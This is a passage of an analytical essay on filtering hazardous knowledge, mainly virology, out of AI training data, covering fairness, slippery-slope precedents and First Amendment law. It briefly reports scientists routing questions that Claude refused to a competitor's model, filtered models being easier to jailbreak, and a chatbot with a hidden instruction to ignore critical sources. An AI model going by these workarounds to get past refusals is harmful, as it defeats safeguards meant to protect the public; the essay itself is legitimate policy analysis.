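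It is less clear that leaving a paper out of a model interferes with anyone. Pettit doesn't usually count failing to help people as interference, but he makes exceptions, such as a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. Unlike that pharmacist, the developer has a reason, and the doctor can usually find the paper elsewhere. On Pettit's account, then, filtering is at most a mild form of domination today. It would become more serious if doctors came to depend on a few models and stopped checking the literature.

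Norman Daniels and James Sabin addressed a similar problem with American health insurers, private companies that decide which treatments to pay for. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), they asked why patients should accept a company's limits on coverage. People disagree too deeply about fairness to settle every case by principle, so Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions for a fair process. The table applies these conditions to filtering.

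| Condition | For a health insurer | For a training-data filter today |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them | OpenAI described the gpt-oss filter in one sentence, while EleutherAI published most of its method |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant | Preventing mass deaths clearly qualifies, but saving money or time may not |
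| Revision and appeals | Patients can dispute a decision, and the insurer reconsiders when new evidence appears | A developer can change the filter for its next model, but nobody has a way to appeal |
| Enforcement | A regulator or voluntary body makes sure the insurer meets the other conditions | No outside body checks filters in this way |

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay is told so in writing, but users get no such notice when a developer filters knowledge out of a model. Patients, however, have usually paid for cover and may have no alternative, whereas nobody is entitled to a chatbot that knows virology. Daniels and Sabin's conditions would still be a reasonable standard for developers, because a company could meet them and continue filtering.

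Public anger sometimes takes the place of a formal appeal against a developer's decision. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page document that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker help with advanced AI development. The limit did not concern biology or training data. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same work it was hindering elsewhere. By the next day, the company had apologized and promised to make the limits visible, but it kept them.

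These critics succeeded because they had large followings, could read about the restriction and wanted a change that Anthropic could make quickly. A hospital doctor who suspects a gap in a model's training has none of these advantages.

### Editorial freedom

Developers can reply that they choose training data as editors choose articles and librarians choose books, and that no author has a right to appear in an anthology. Forcing a company to train its model on virology that it considers dangerous would be troubling too, whether or not the law protects the company's choice.

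Journals and libraries also choose what to include, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that developers must include everything. It is a much less convincing reason for developers not to explain what they exclude. Journals tell authors when they reject a paper, and many libraries publish their selection policies. Readers can also search a library's catalogue and find that a book isn't there, but a model's users have no catalogue to search.

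Editors also compete with one another. After two journals rejected the horsepox paper, a third published it. Comparing developers to editors therefore works best if users who dislike one developer's choices can easily switch to another.

### Whether users can switch models

Constantinides and Quick show that switching can be easy. Their whole comparison cost $4.59, and no answer from an open-weight model cost more than a dollar. Marshall and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. The Chinese models therefore give scientists a real alternative, which weakens the claim that a handful of American companies control what models may know.

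But switching models helps only users who notice a problem. Quick and Constantinides knew that Opus 5.5 had refused, but the doctor with the transplant patient may get no such warning. Even if she did, she would struggle to find out which other models were filtered. O'Brien said in 2025 that he had seen little about data filtering from the makers of open models.

Having ten developers to choose from also helps less if they all leave out the same things. Several companies could adopt the same public test as their definition of danger, and the test's mistakes would then affect all their models. A four-month delay may matter to a scientist who is working on an outbreak or who needs an ability that only the newest closed models have. Some hospitals and government laboratories may not allow Chinese models.

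Users may not get the model they choose. Anthropic reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and displayed the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has an interest in making this accusation. If the report is accurate, a customer who chose Kimi to escape Claude's restrictions could have ended up with Claude anyway. Users can avoid this by running a downloaded copy of the model.

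The main problem with this defence is that it undermines the reason for filtering. If a scientist can easily switch to a model that includes the missing virology, so can someone planning an attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions in BioTIER. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the scientists used a platform that automatically sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Marshall and colleagues point out that switching models takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist, so beginners can do it too.

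A developer can't claim both that its filter keeps dangerous knowledge from the public and that the public can easily get that knowledge from another model. It could say that its filter contributes to a standard other developers should adopt, which is roughly what Marshall and colleagues want. If every developer adopted the standard, people could no longer get the excluded material by switching models, and it would matter far more than it does now who wrote the standard.

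### Leaving the material in is also a private decision

The legitimacy argument applies equally to developers that don't filter. A company that releases a capable open-weight model without removing any virology exposes everyone to whatever risk that creates. People who might die in an epidemic have no more say in that choice than virologists have in a decision to filter.

Some politicians worry more that companies will block too little than that they will block too much. After Anthropic's September report, Common Dreams quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Like the critics, Casar objects to leaving such decisions to companies.

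This reply works against the view that an unfiltered model is the neutral choice. It doesn't excuse secrecy, since a developer can publish its reasons and answer objections whether it keeps the material or removes it. It also strengthens the case for letting someone outside the company set the rule, much as the government asked an advisory board with outside experts to consider the bird flu papers. Whether that would be better depends on who sets the rule and how well the public can check it, because a government that can tell developers which virology to remove may be tempted to add other subjects.

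## Whether filters built for weapons knowledge will be used on other subjects

Once a developer can run a filter over its whole corpus, adding another subject takes little work. Critics therefore fear that filters built for weapons knowledge will be used to remove political, historical or other material that a company or government dislikes. Courts and companies have expanded some internet blocking systems beyond their original purpose, though none of those systems works quite like a training-data filter.

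### What a new subject would require

*Deep Ignorance* notes that developers could apply the method behind its biology filter to other domains. To remove material about a political movement, a developer would collect documents about it, write a new keyword list and retrain the classifier, but could keep most of the software. Running the filter took EleutherAI's team only about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. If the filter were a large language model with written rules, like one that Chen and colleagues tested, the developer would only have to rewrite the rules.

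Reusing a filter on another subject is harder than it sounds. The new filter would affect only the next model, and the developer would need good labels to build it. Even with WMDP's ready-made collection of papers, EleutherAI's filter deleted a page about basketball. People disagree far more about what counts as extremism than about what counts as virology, so a filter for extremism would probably make more mistakes, though a censor who doesn't mind deleting too much could accept them.

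Some developers are already considering filters for another subject. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage people, and documents that encourage such behaviour.

### Three ways one step can lead to another

The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. The obvious difference between virology and politics doesn't rule out a slippery slope, because people can see a clear line between two policies and still choose to cross it.

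Volokh describes several mechanisms, three of which matter most here. The first is lower cost. He imagines a town where voters are considering street cameras and never change their minds about surveillance. Twenty percent want no cameras, 20% want basic cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with face recognition but would settle for basic ones. In the second and third groups, 30% would vote against any system that costs money.

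| Proposal | Support before the town has cameras | Support once basic cameras are up |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cameras | 56% | Already in place |
| Cameras with face recognition | 42% | 60% |

Volokh assumes that once the town has paid for basic cameras, adding face recognition costs nothing extra. That removes the objection about money, so the town gets face recognition, which it would have rejected at the start. The voters who wanted only basic cameras helped bring about something they opposed.

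This argument works only if cost was holding back filters on other subjects, which is doubtful. A nonprofit and a few partners built a working filter on a modest budget, so a government that wanted a political filter could build one without waiting for a virology filter. To show that lower cost mattered, a critic would need a case in which a company or government wanted to remove a subject, held back because of the expense or difficulty, and went ahead once a weapons filter existed, but no such case is publicly known.

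But Volokh also counts legal obstacles as costs. American police can't search every home for guns, but a register of gun owners might give them grounds to search particular homes. Similarly, a developer with a working filter can no longer use the excuse that filtering is impractical, which could matter a great deal if a court or ministry asked for a second filter.

The second mechanism is a change in attitudes. People with no firm view often treat an existing rule as evidence that it is sensible. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in government contracting rose from 43% to 57% when people heard that Congress had enacted them. He expects the effect to be strongest on complicated subjects that few people feel strongly about, and training data fits that description well. Researchers could test this by telling half the people in a survey that developers already remove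 weapons research, then asking everyone whether developers should also remove extremist writing or bad medical advice. No such survey seems to have been published.

The third mechanism is that people tolerate small steps. Voters are busy, and journalists would rather cover the first change in a series than the sixth. A developer might extend its filters from weapons to making illegal drugs, then to methods of self-harm, then to false claims about vaccines, without any step being big enough to cause a public dispute. The evidence would be a dated series of filtering rules that added subjects one at a time and ended with one people would have rejected at the outset. Companies don't publish their rules, so outsiders can't look for that pattern, but a company that filters in secret also doesn't need small steps to avoid objections.

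Volokh relies mostly on hypothetical examples because it is usually very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or both would have happened anyway. He also points out that a first step can make the second less likely if it alarms people enough to organize against it.

### Cleanfeed

The best-documented precedent is British. In 2004 BT, the country's largest internet provider, voluntarily began using a system called Cleanfeed to block customers' access to child-abuse images. Even then, people could see that copyright holders might want to use it. According to *Newzbin2* (McIntyre, 2011), BT thought it was an unlikely target for a lawsuit and said that if the pressure to block other things became too great, it "would simply cancel the project".

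Seven years later, film studios took BT to court over Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. The High Court had already ruled against an earlier version of the site, but new owners had moved it abroad. The studios asked the court to make BT block it with Cleanfeed, the system BT already used against child-abuse images. Meale's *NewzBin2* (2011) describes BT's warning that many similar requests would follow. The judge, Richard Arnold, thought this unlikely because suing was expensive and copyright holders would concentrate on the worst offenders. He ruled for the studios in July 2011. According to BBC News' *BT ordered to block links to Newzbin 2 website*, no court had ordered an internet provider to block such a site before. The final order, reproduced in SCL's *Newzbin Block*, named Cleanfeed and gave BT 14 days to comply.

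Cleanfeed made the studios' case easier. A film industry representative said the studios had chosen BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place". Without Cleanfeed, BT might have argued that the order was unclear. Arnold answered that the order "merely requires BT to implement an existing technical solution", and BT had not called the cost excessive. McIntyre concluded that BT had made itself a target.

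It is less clear that Cleanfeed caused the blocking of pirate sites. Parliament gave courts the power to order such blocking in 2003, the year before Cleanfeed began, to implement a European copyright directive. The studios could have asked for a blocking order even if BT had never blocked anything. Cleanfeed probably made the first order come sooner and made it harder to resist, which is enough to count as a slippery slope under Volokh's definition.

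Later extensions were easier. In 2014 Arnold ordered the five biggest providers to block sites that sold fake Cartier watches and other counterfeit goods. Wiggin's *Cartier v BT* explains that trade mark law had no blocking provision like the one in copyright law, so Arnold adopted the conditions that courts had developed for pirate sites. The Supreme Court decided in *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018) that trade mark owners must pay the reasonable cost of carrying out each order, but not the cost of the blocking systems. It observed that the providers would have needed most of that equipment anyway, for example to block child-abuse images or offer parental controls. This resembles Volokh's camera example, except that a court rather than voters made the second decision.

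Later events have supported BT's 2011 warning more than the judge's answer to it. By May 2026, British internet providers had blocked hundreds of sites, including Sci-Hub, which gives away research papers without the publishers' permission, according to ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access to Internet Piracy* (2026). The High Court had also just approved a broader kind of order, which lets film companies add any piracy service that meets set criteria without a new application for each domain. The order lasts six months, and the companies must report to the court on how they use it.

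To get these orders, copyright and trade mark owners have had to persuade a judge that the sites broke the law, and they were not trying to suppress political opinions. Britain came closer to political blocking in 2022, when the government used sanctions law to make internet providers block the websites of RT and Sputnik, two Russian state news outlets. The providers' existing blocking systems made it easier to comply, but the government acted because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

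If AI developers follow the same path, they are likely to filter next for material that a court or much of the public already condemns, and copyright violations are an obvious candidate. A company that scores every document for hazard will find it hard to tell a novelist that it can't search the same documents for her books. Many authors would welcome having their books removed, so critics of a filter would not always oppose its extension to new subjects.

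### Shared lists of banned images and videos

Large websites recognize known child-abuse images by their hashes, short codes that software computes from a file. Copies of a picture produce the same hash or a very similar one, so companies can share hashes without sharing the pictures. Child-safety organizations have kept their lists to child abuse, but the technique spread to terrorism in 2016, when technology companies set up a separate database for terrorist content. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) now runs that database.

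That database has widened in stages. It first covered images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, according to GIFCT. In 2019 GIFCT added footage of violence filmed or streamed by the attackers themselves. After a report in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and links to terrorist material. In its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), GIFCT promised to go beyond official lists only "in a deliberate manner with well-defined parameters". By 2023 the database held about 390,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT (2025).

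This looks like a series of small steps, some of which people outside the companies had asked for. The Hill's *Tech coalition expands tracking of extremist content* reported that many of the people GIFCT consulted thought the database was too narrow. It had concentrated on groups such as al-Qaeda and ISIS, so it missed much of the material that white supremacists produce. Volokh describes a similar mechanism, in which people extend a rule because it seems unfair to apply it to one group and not another. A developer that filtered out writing by jihadists would soon face the same demand to cover other groups.

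All the additions to GIFCT's database still concern violent extremism, but a manifesto is also a political text that historians and journalists have good reasons to read. The database expanded from videos of killings to written arguments in about five years, though nobody at GIFCT set out to censor politics.

### Apple's abandoned plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child-abuse images before uploading them to iCloud storage. Apple would review an account only after about 30 matches. It would use only images that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had listed, and it promised to refuse if a government asked for anything else.

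Critics didn't think Apple could keep that promise. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University, who had built a similar system, warned in The Washington Post that the design wasn't limited to child abuse, since a company could swap in any other list. More than 90 campaign groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple paused the work in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 an Apple executive made the same argument as the critics in a letter to a child-safety group, writing that scanning for one type of content could create demands to scan for others.

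Because Apple never launched the system, nobody knows whether governments would have tried to extend it. The case shows that slippery-slope arguments can persuade a very large company, but not that this one was correct. Dropping the plan also meant giving up a system that might have helped to find people who were sharing images of abuse. Volokh calls this kind of loss a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people give up a policy they consider good because they don't trust others to stop there.

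Scanning people's private photos is much more intrusive than removing published papers from a corpus, so hazard filtering may never provoke as much anger. Apple's critics also had detailed documents from the company to respond to, and AI companies rarely publish that kind of detail about their filters.

### What developers filtered before weapons

Defenders of hazard filtering can reply that it sets no new precedent. In 2019, Google researchers built C4, a widely used corpus, from a copy of Common Crawl and removed every page containing a word on a public list of obscene terms. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work on altering training data to make models less toxic or less likely to reveal private information. If a working filter were enough to lead companies into political censorship, that censorship could have begun years before anyone filtered virology. There is no public evidence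 that a Western developer has deliberately deleted a political viewpoint from its corpus.

This reply is strong against critics who think hazard filtering is the first step towards wider filtering, but weaker against those who think other subjects were filtered before it. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) says the company reduced the amount of erotic text in the training data. Its GPT-4o system card (2024) lists child-abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN information as targets of its data filters. OpenAI, at least, therefore seems to have added weapons to a system it was already using for other subjects. "Hateful content" is also much closer to political opinion than anything in virology, and people disagree bitterly about what it covers.

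The older filters also did unintended damage. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that C4's word list removed 42% of the documents written in African American English, but only about 6% of those in the English typical of white Americans. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, many of which were not sexual or offensive. A filter can therefore remove material well outside its intended subject without anyone deciding to extend it. Better classifiers would reduce that problem, but they would not prevent anyone from deliberately applying a filter to another subject.

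### China's rules on training data

China already requires developers to filter training data for political content. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and use lawful training data. A technical document from February 2024 explains how developers should comply. They must sample each source before using it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They must then use keywords, classifiers or manual checks to filter what they collect. The document lists 31 risks, and the first group includes inciting subversion and damaging the country's image, alongside terrorism and pornography. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

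Researchers have measured what Chinese models leave out, mostly by studying their answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's 32%, compared with less than 3% for models from OpenAI and Meta. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

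The training-data rules may not be the main cause of these omissions. Chinese models were also more evasive when Pan and Xu asked in English, although far more uncensored text is available in English than in Chinese. This suggests developers suppress much of the material after pretraining. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often say false things about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

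China imposed political rules on chatbots before it advised filtering weapons data, so a critic can't use it as an example of weapons filters spreading to politics. The Chinese government had been blocking foreign websites and making companies delete posts for many years before it regulated chatbots, and it then applied the same political rules to them. Official advice to exclude data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training came in a safety framework published in September 2024, more than a year after the political rules for chatbots. The government censors every medium it can, and it would almost certainly have regulated chatbots in the same way if no American company had ever filtered virology.

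China's example shows that a government can require a whole industry to filter its training data, and can easily list political subjects alongside violent ones. Other governments could copy the procedure. So far, Chinese companies seem to rely heavily on refusals and evasive answers, which outsiders can remove from open-weight models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had further trained to answer questions about censored topics. Because outsiders can undo refusals this way, a censor who wanted to keep an open-weight model from discussing a topic would have the same reason to prefer filtering as a developer who fears a bioweapon.

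### The American order on "woke AI"

The nearest American example is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and neutral, which means not favouring what the order calls ideological dogmas. Its main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that breaks these terms may have to pay for its model's replacement. Guidance to agencies followed in December 2025.

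The order covers what models say and doesn't tell developers to remove anything from their training data. It applies only to government purchases, and the Constitution limits how far an American government could go beyond that. It also forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, so a company that deleted one side of a political argument from its training data might violate it. Nothing in the order suggests that hazard filtering inspired it. The officials who wrote it were reacting to chatbots and image generators they considered too left-wing, such as one that changed the race of historical figures.

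Critics can fairly cite the order for the narrower point that elected governments, as well as authoritarian ones, care about the politics of AI models. The order ties government purchasing to one administration's view of neutrality, and a later administration with different politics could use the same purchasing power to demand something else. A developer that wanted government contracts and already had a filter could then use it to comply, though other methods would probably be more convenient.

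### Why filters suit facts better than opinions

Companies have easier ways than filtering to change a model's politics. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had standing instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. Adding the one-sentence instruction required no training, whereas a filter would have required training a new model.

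Filtering may also work badly on attitudes. *Deep Ignorance* contrasts its results on biology with two studies of filtering out toxic and other harmful text, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had learned from the harmful text. EleutherAI's team ran further tests on the models from the first study and found that filtering didn't consistently help them withstand hostile fine-tuning. A prompt containing a few examples of bad behaviour could also make them misbehave.

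The team offers a tentative explanation. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a model can't learn it once they are removed. Being rude, or willing to help with something harmful, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from all sorts of ordinary text. By the same reasoning, a filter could keep a model from learning a virus's genome but would struggle to make it support a particular party. Even without opposition newspapers, a model could still learn how people criticize a government from the novels, history books and foreign news in the corpus.

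However, there is some evidence that a censored source can affect the associations a model learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained simple language models on two Chinese encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the Chinese version of Wikipedia. In the model trained on Baidu Baike, "democracy" was closer to "chaos", while in the Wikipedia model it was closer to "stability". But the two encyclopedias differ in what their writers added as well as in what censors removed, and a large commercial model learns from many more sources.

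Even if the hypothesis is right, opinions would be safer from filtering than facts. A government may not mind whether a model's answers are favorable to it, as long as users can't learn from them how many people died in a flood or which official's family owned the company that built the dam. Facts like these are as precise as a mutation in a virus. The killings around Tiananmen Square appear in so many books, films and songs that a filter would probably miss some mentions, but it could completely remove a village protest that only three newspapers covered.

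## What the law allows governments to require

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private businesses, so an American company can delete a virology paper from its own training data without violating it. If Congress or a state ordered the deletion, the order would raise a constitutional question. No court is known to have ruled on such an order, so lawyers have to argue from cases about newsfeeds, prescription records, encryption programs and the hydrogen bomb.

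The First Amendment may protect a developer's decision to filter training data. If choosing that data is a form of editing, a law requiring developers to include virology would be open to challenge, much like a law dictating what a newspaper prints.

### A hypothetical statute

Suppose that after an outbreak of bird flu, Congress bans training language models on documents that describe how to make any of 20 listed viruses spread more easily, resist drugs or evade vaccines. The ban covers published papers, and a developer that breaks it pays a large fine. Journals may still print the papers, and anyone may read them.

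A developer challenging this law would first have to persuade a court that the law restricts expression. The court would then decide which test to apply, and that choice often determines the outcome.

| How the court sees the law | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates conduct or a product, not speech | Rational basis | A legitimate purpose and a reasonable way of pursuing it |
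| It affects speech, but for reasons unrelated to what the speech says | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest, and a burden on speech not much greater than necessary |
| It restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| It stops speech before publication | Prior restraint | For a ban, direct, immediate and irreparable harm; for a licensing scheme, clear standards, quick decisions and review by a court |

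### Whether choosing training data is expression

The developer's best precedent is probably *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) applies this reasoning to the choice of training data, which shapes a model's answers. Barthold wrote the paper while at the think tank TechFreedom and has since joined NetChoice, the industry group that challenged the laws.

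Paradis (2024) makes a similar argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, pointing out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden (2026) discusses *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as speech that a state couldn't compel. Anthropic's employees also put values into words and then train a model on them. Both comparisons apply better to opinions and values than to virology.

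But the U.S. Supreme Court protects facts too. *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011) concerned records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Pharmacies sold these to data companies, whose reports helped drug makers aim their sales pitches, and Vermont restricted the trade. Another court had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire as restrictions on conduct, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* That court had compared the records to beef jerky. The Supreme Court disagreed and struck down Vermont's law. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Sorrell v. IMS Health*.

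The Court objected that Vermont had burdened particular content and particular speakers. The hypothetical statute does both, since it covers only some virology and applies to AI developers but not publishers. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Vermont's data companies sold their reports to people who read them, while a developer that trains a model on a paper doesn't show it to anyone by doing so.

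Programmers won limited legal protection for code in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the program or his paper about it, according to Lawfare. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him 2–1. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its export rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but added that judges should also consider what the code does.

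In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not a model's weights. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein also doubt that weights are speech, because nobody writes them or can read them. They don't think a model's answers are messages from its developer either, since ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of a beetle that OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about.

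These arguments only partly answer the developer, because the hypothetical statute regulates the choice of ordinary, readable papers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a more relevant objection in *Moody*, asking whether a company makes an expressive choice when it relies on a language model to decide which posts are hateful. A judge could ask the same about a hazard filter, especially one like EleutherAI's, because a language model picked its keywords and nobody read most of what the filter deleted. Barthold replies that an editor keeps its rights even if it accepts nearly everything, and that a library is still protected although nobody knows every view in its books.

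### Recent rulings on chatbots

Judge Anne Conway relied on Barrett's question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. It compared its chatbots to video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", Courthouse News reported.

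The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. Conway left room to reconsider by adding "at this stage", and she let the company defend its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, as the Free Speech Center reported. The case later settled, so no appeals court ruled on either point.

A federal court in San Jose drew a different distinction in August 2026. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court held that the Constitution protects a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend speech. Techdirt thinks the ruling is badly wrong. If other courts follow it, a developer's own decision to filter out virology would probably be protected. The effect on the hypothetical statute, which punishes developers for keeping papers in their training data, is less clear, because training on a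 paper isn't blocking it or quite recommending it.

Whether and how far the First Amendment covers training data is therefore unsettled. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive, a lot of it isn't, and the hard part is telling which is which. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* notes that machine-made works have been addressed in copyright law for nearly a decade but remain unresolved in First Amendment law.

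### Training as conduct, and models as products

The government could argue that training is an industrial process. Software adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody tells anybody anything in the process. On that view, a ban on training with certain papers is like a ban on using a certain chemical in a factory.

Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) would give AI output only the weaker protection that applies when a government regulates loudspeakers or other tools people use to communicate. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights* describes a group of lawyers and scholars who go further, including Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project. They don't think the First Amendment protects what language models produce.

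The mother in *Garcia* argued that the chatbot was a product, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Product law lets courts hold a manufacturer responsible for an unsafe design. Barthold answers that books and films are products too. A publisher might be liable if a book's binding exploded, but not for a dangerous idea in it. The free-speech group FIRE also sided with the company, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection the government could dictate what information AI systems may provide.

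Barthold's argument is more convincing for the hypothetical statute, because Congress would be restricting the papers because of what a model might tell people. The product view is more convincing for a system that acts without explaining anything, such as an agent that runs laboratory equipment. It may also suit biological foundation models. Paradis limits his argument to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding gets only the protection that scientific data gets. A law that kept viral sequences out of Evo 2 might therefore be easier to defend than one that kept virology papers out of a chatbot, although Evo 2's developers could cite *Sorrell* against it.

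### Whether the statute targets content

If the First Amendment does apply, the hypothetical statute is vulnerable because it is content-based. A law is content-based when it singles out speech by topic or message, and this statute specifies the topics it covers.

The government would answer that its concern is what a finished model can do, not the content of any paper. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for software. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The Supreme Court was also deferential in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It applied no more than intermediate scrutiny to the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users, largely because the concern about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to what people posted.

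But a virology paper, unlike the DVD program, does nothing until a person acts on it. Even Mark and Scher, who want courts to uphold AI safety laws, think guarding against biological misuse will probably require filtering text by its content. They advise lawmakers to prepare for strict scrutiny.

Congress could make a law more likely to survive in court by regulating the model instead of the data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models either to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions against their misuse. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein thought courts would apply intermediate scrutiny at most to the bill, though they agreed that courts would strike down a law forbidding models to criticize the government. Under a law like SB 1047, a developer could filter its data, rely on the model to refuse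 dangerous requests, or keep its weights private, so the government wouldn't be choosing which papers to remove.

### Whether the government could justify it

Under strict scrutiny, the government would easily show a compelling interest in preventing a pandemic. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist groups, even when the support was training in how to settle disputes peacefully. The Court didn't require proof that the training would lead to an attack. Mark and Scher infer that a court might accept limits on releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even if no one had yet used a model to make one.

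*Holder* helps the government less than it first appears to, because the ban covered only people who worked with, or under the direction of, groups on an official list. Those people remained free to say the same things independently. A developer, by contrast, trains its model for the general public. Congress has also dealt with dangerous instructions more narrowly. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it in one. The hypothetical statute would punish a developer that had neither that intent nor that knowledge.

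The government would have more trouble with narrow tailoring. Mark and Scher point out that a law needn't be perfectly tailored but mustn't restrict much more speech than its purpose requires, and that a court may doubt that purpose if the law doesn't address most of the danger.

A developer could argue that the statute restricts too much, citing *Smith v. California* (1959), a case Barthold also uses. Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know what was in it. The Supreme Court reasoned that booksellers would then sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A developer with trillions of tokens can't inspect its corpus by hand. If it faced a fine for every listed paper it missed, it would sensibly set its classifier's threshold very low and delete a great deal of harmless medical text. Congress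 could reduce this problem, though not remove it, by punishing only developers that knowingly kept listed papers.

The statute would also leave the same papers online, where a model with a search tool could find them and foreign developers could still train on them. A court would ask why a less restrictive measure, such as blocking dangerous conversations, wouldn't be enough. The government would have a much better answer for open-weight models, where that measure doesn't work.

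The easiest law to defend would therefore be one that covers a short list of methods and applies only to models whose weights the developer intends to publish. The government would still have to explain how much protection a filter gives if someone can undo it so cheaply. Even this law might not survive strict scrutiny.

### The hydrogen bomb case

In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland hadn't used classified documents. Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that if he was wrong to stop the article, the damage to press freedom could be corrected later, whereas a nuclear war would be irreversible.

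The government argued that even public information could become dangerous once someone had gathered it together, an argument that applies well to language models. Warren agreed that it had taken skill to ask the right questions and recognize the relevant facts, which is roughly the help that people fear a model could give a beginner. But he found that the article contained vital concepts that weren't public. The papers covered by the hypothetical statute are already in print, so his decision would only partly support that statute.

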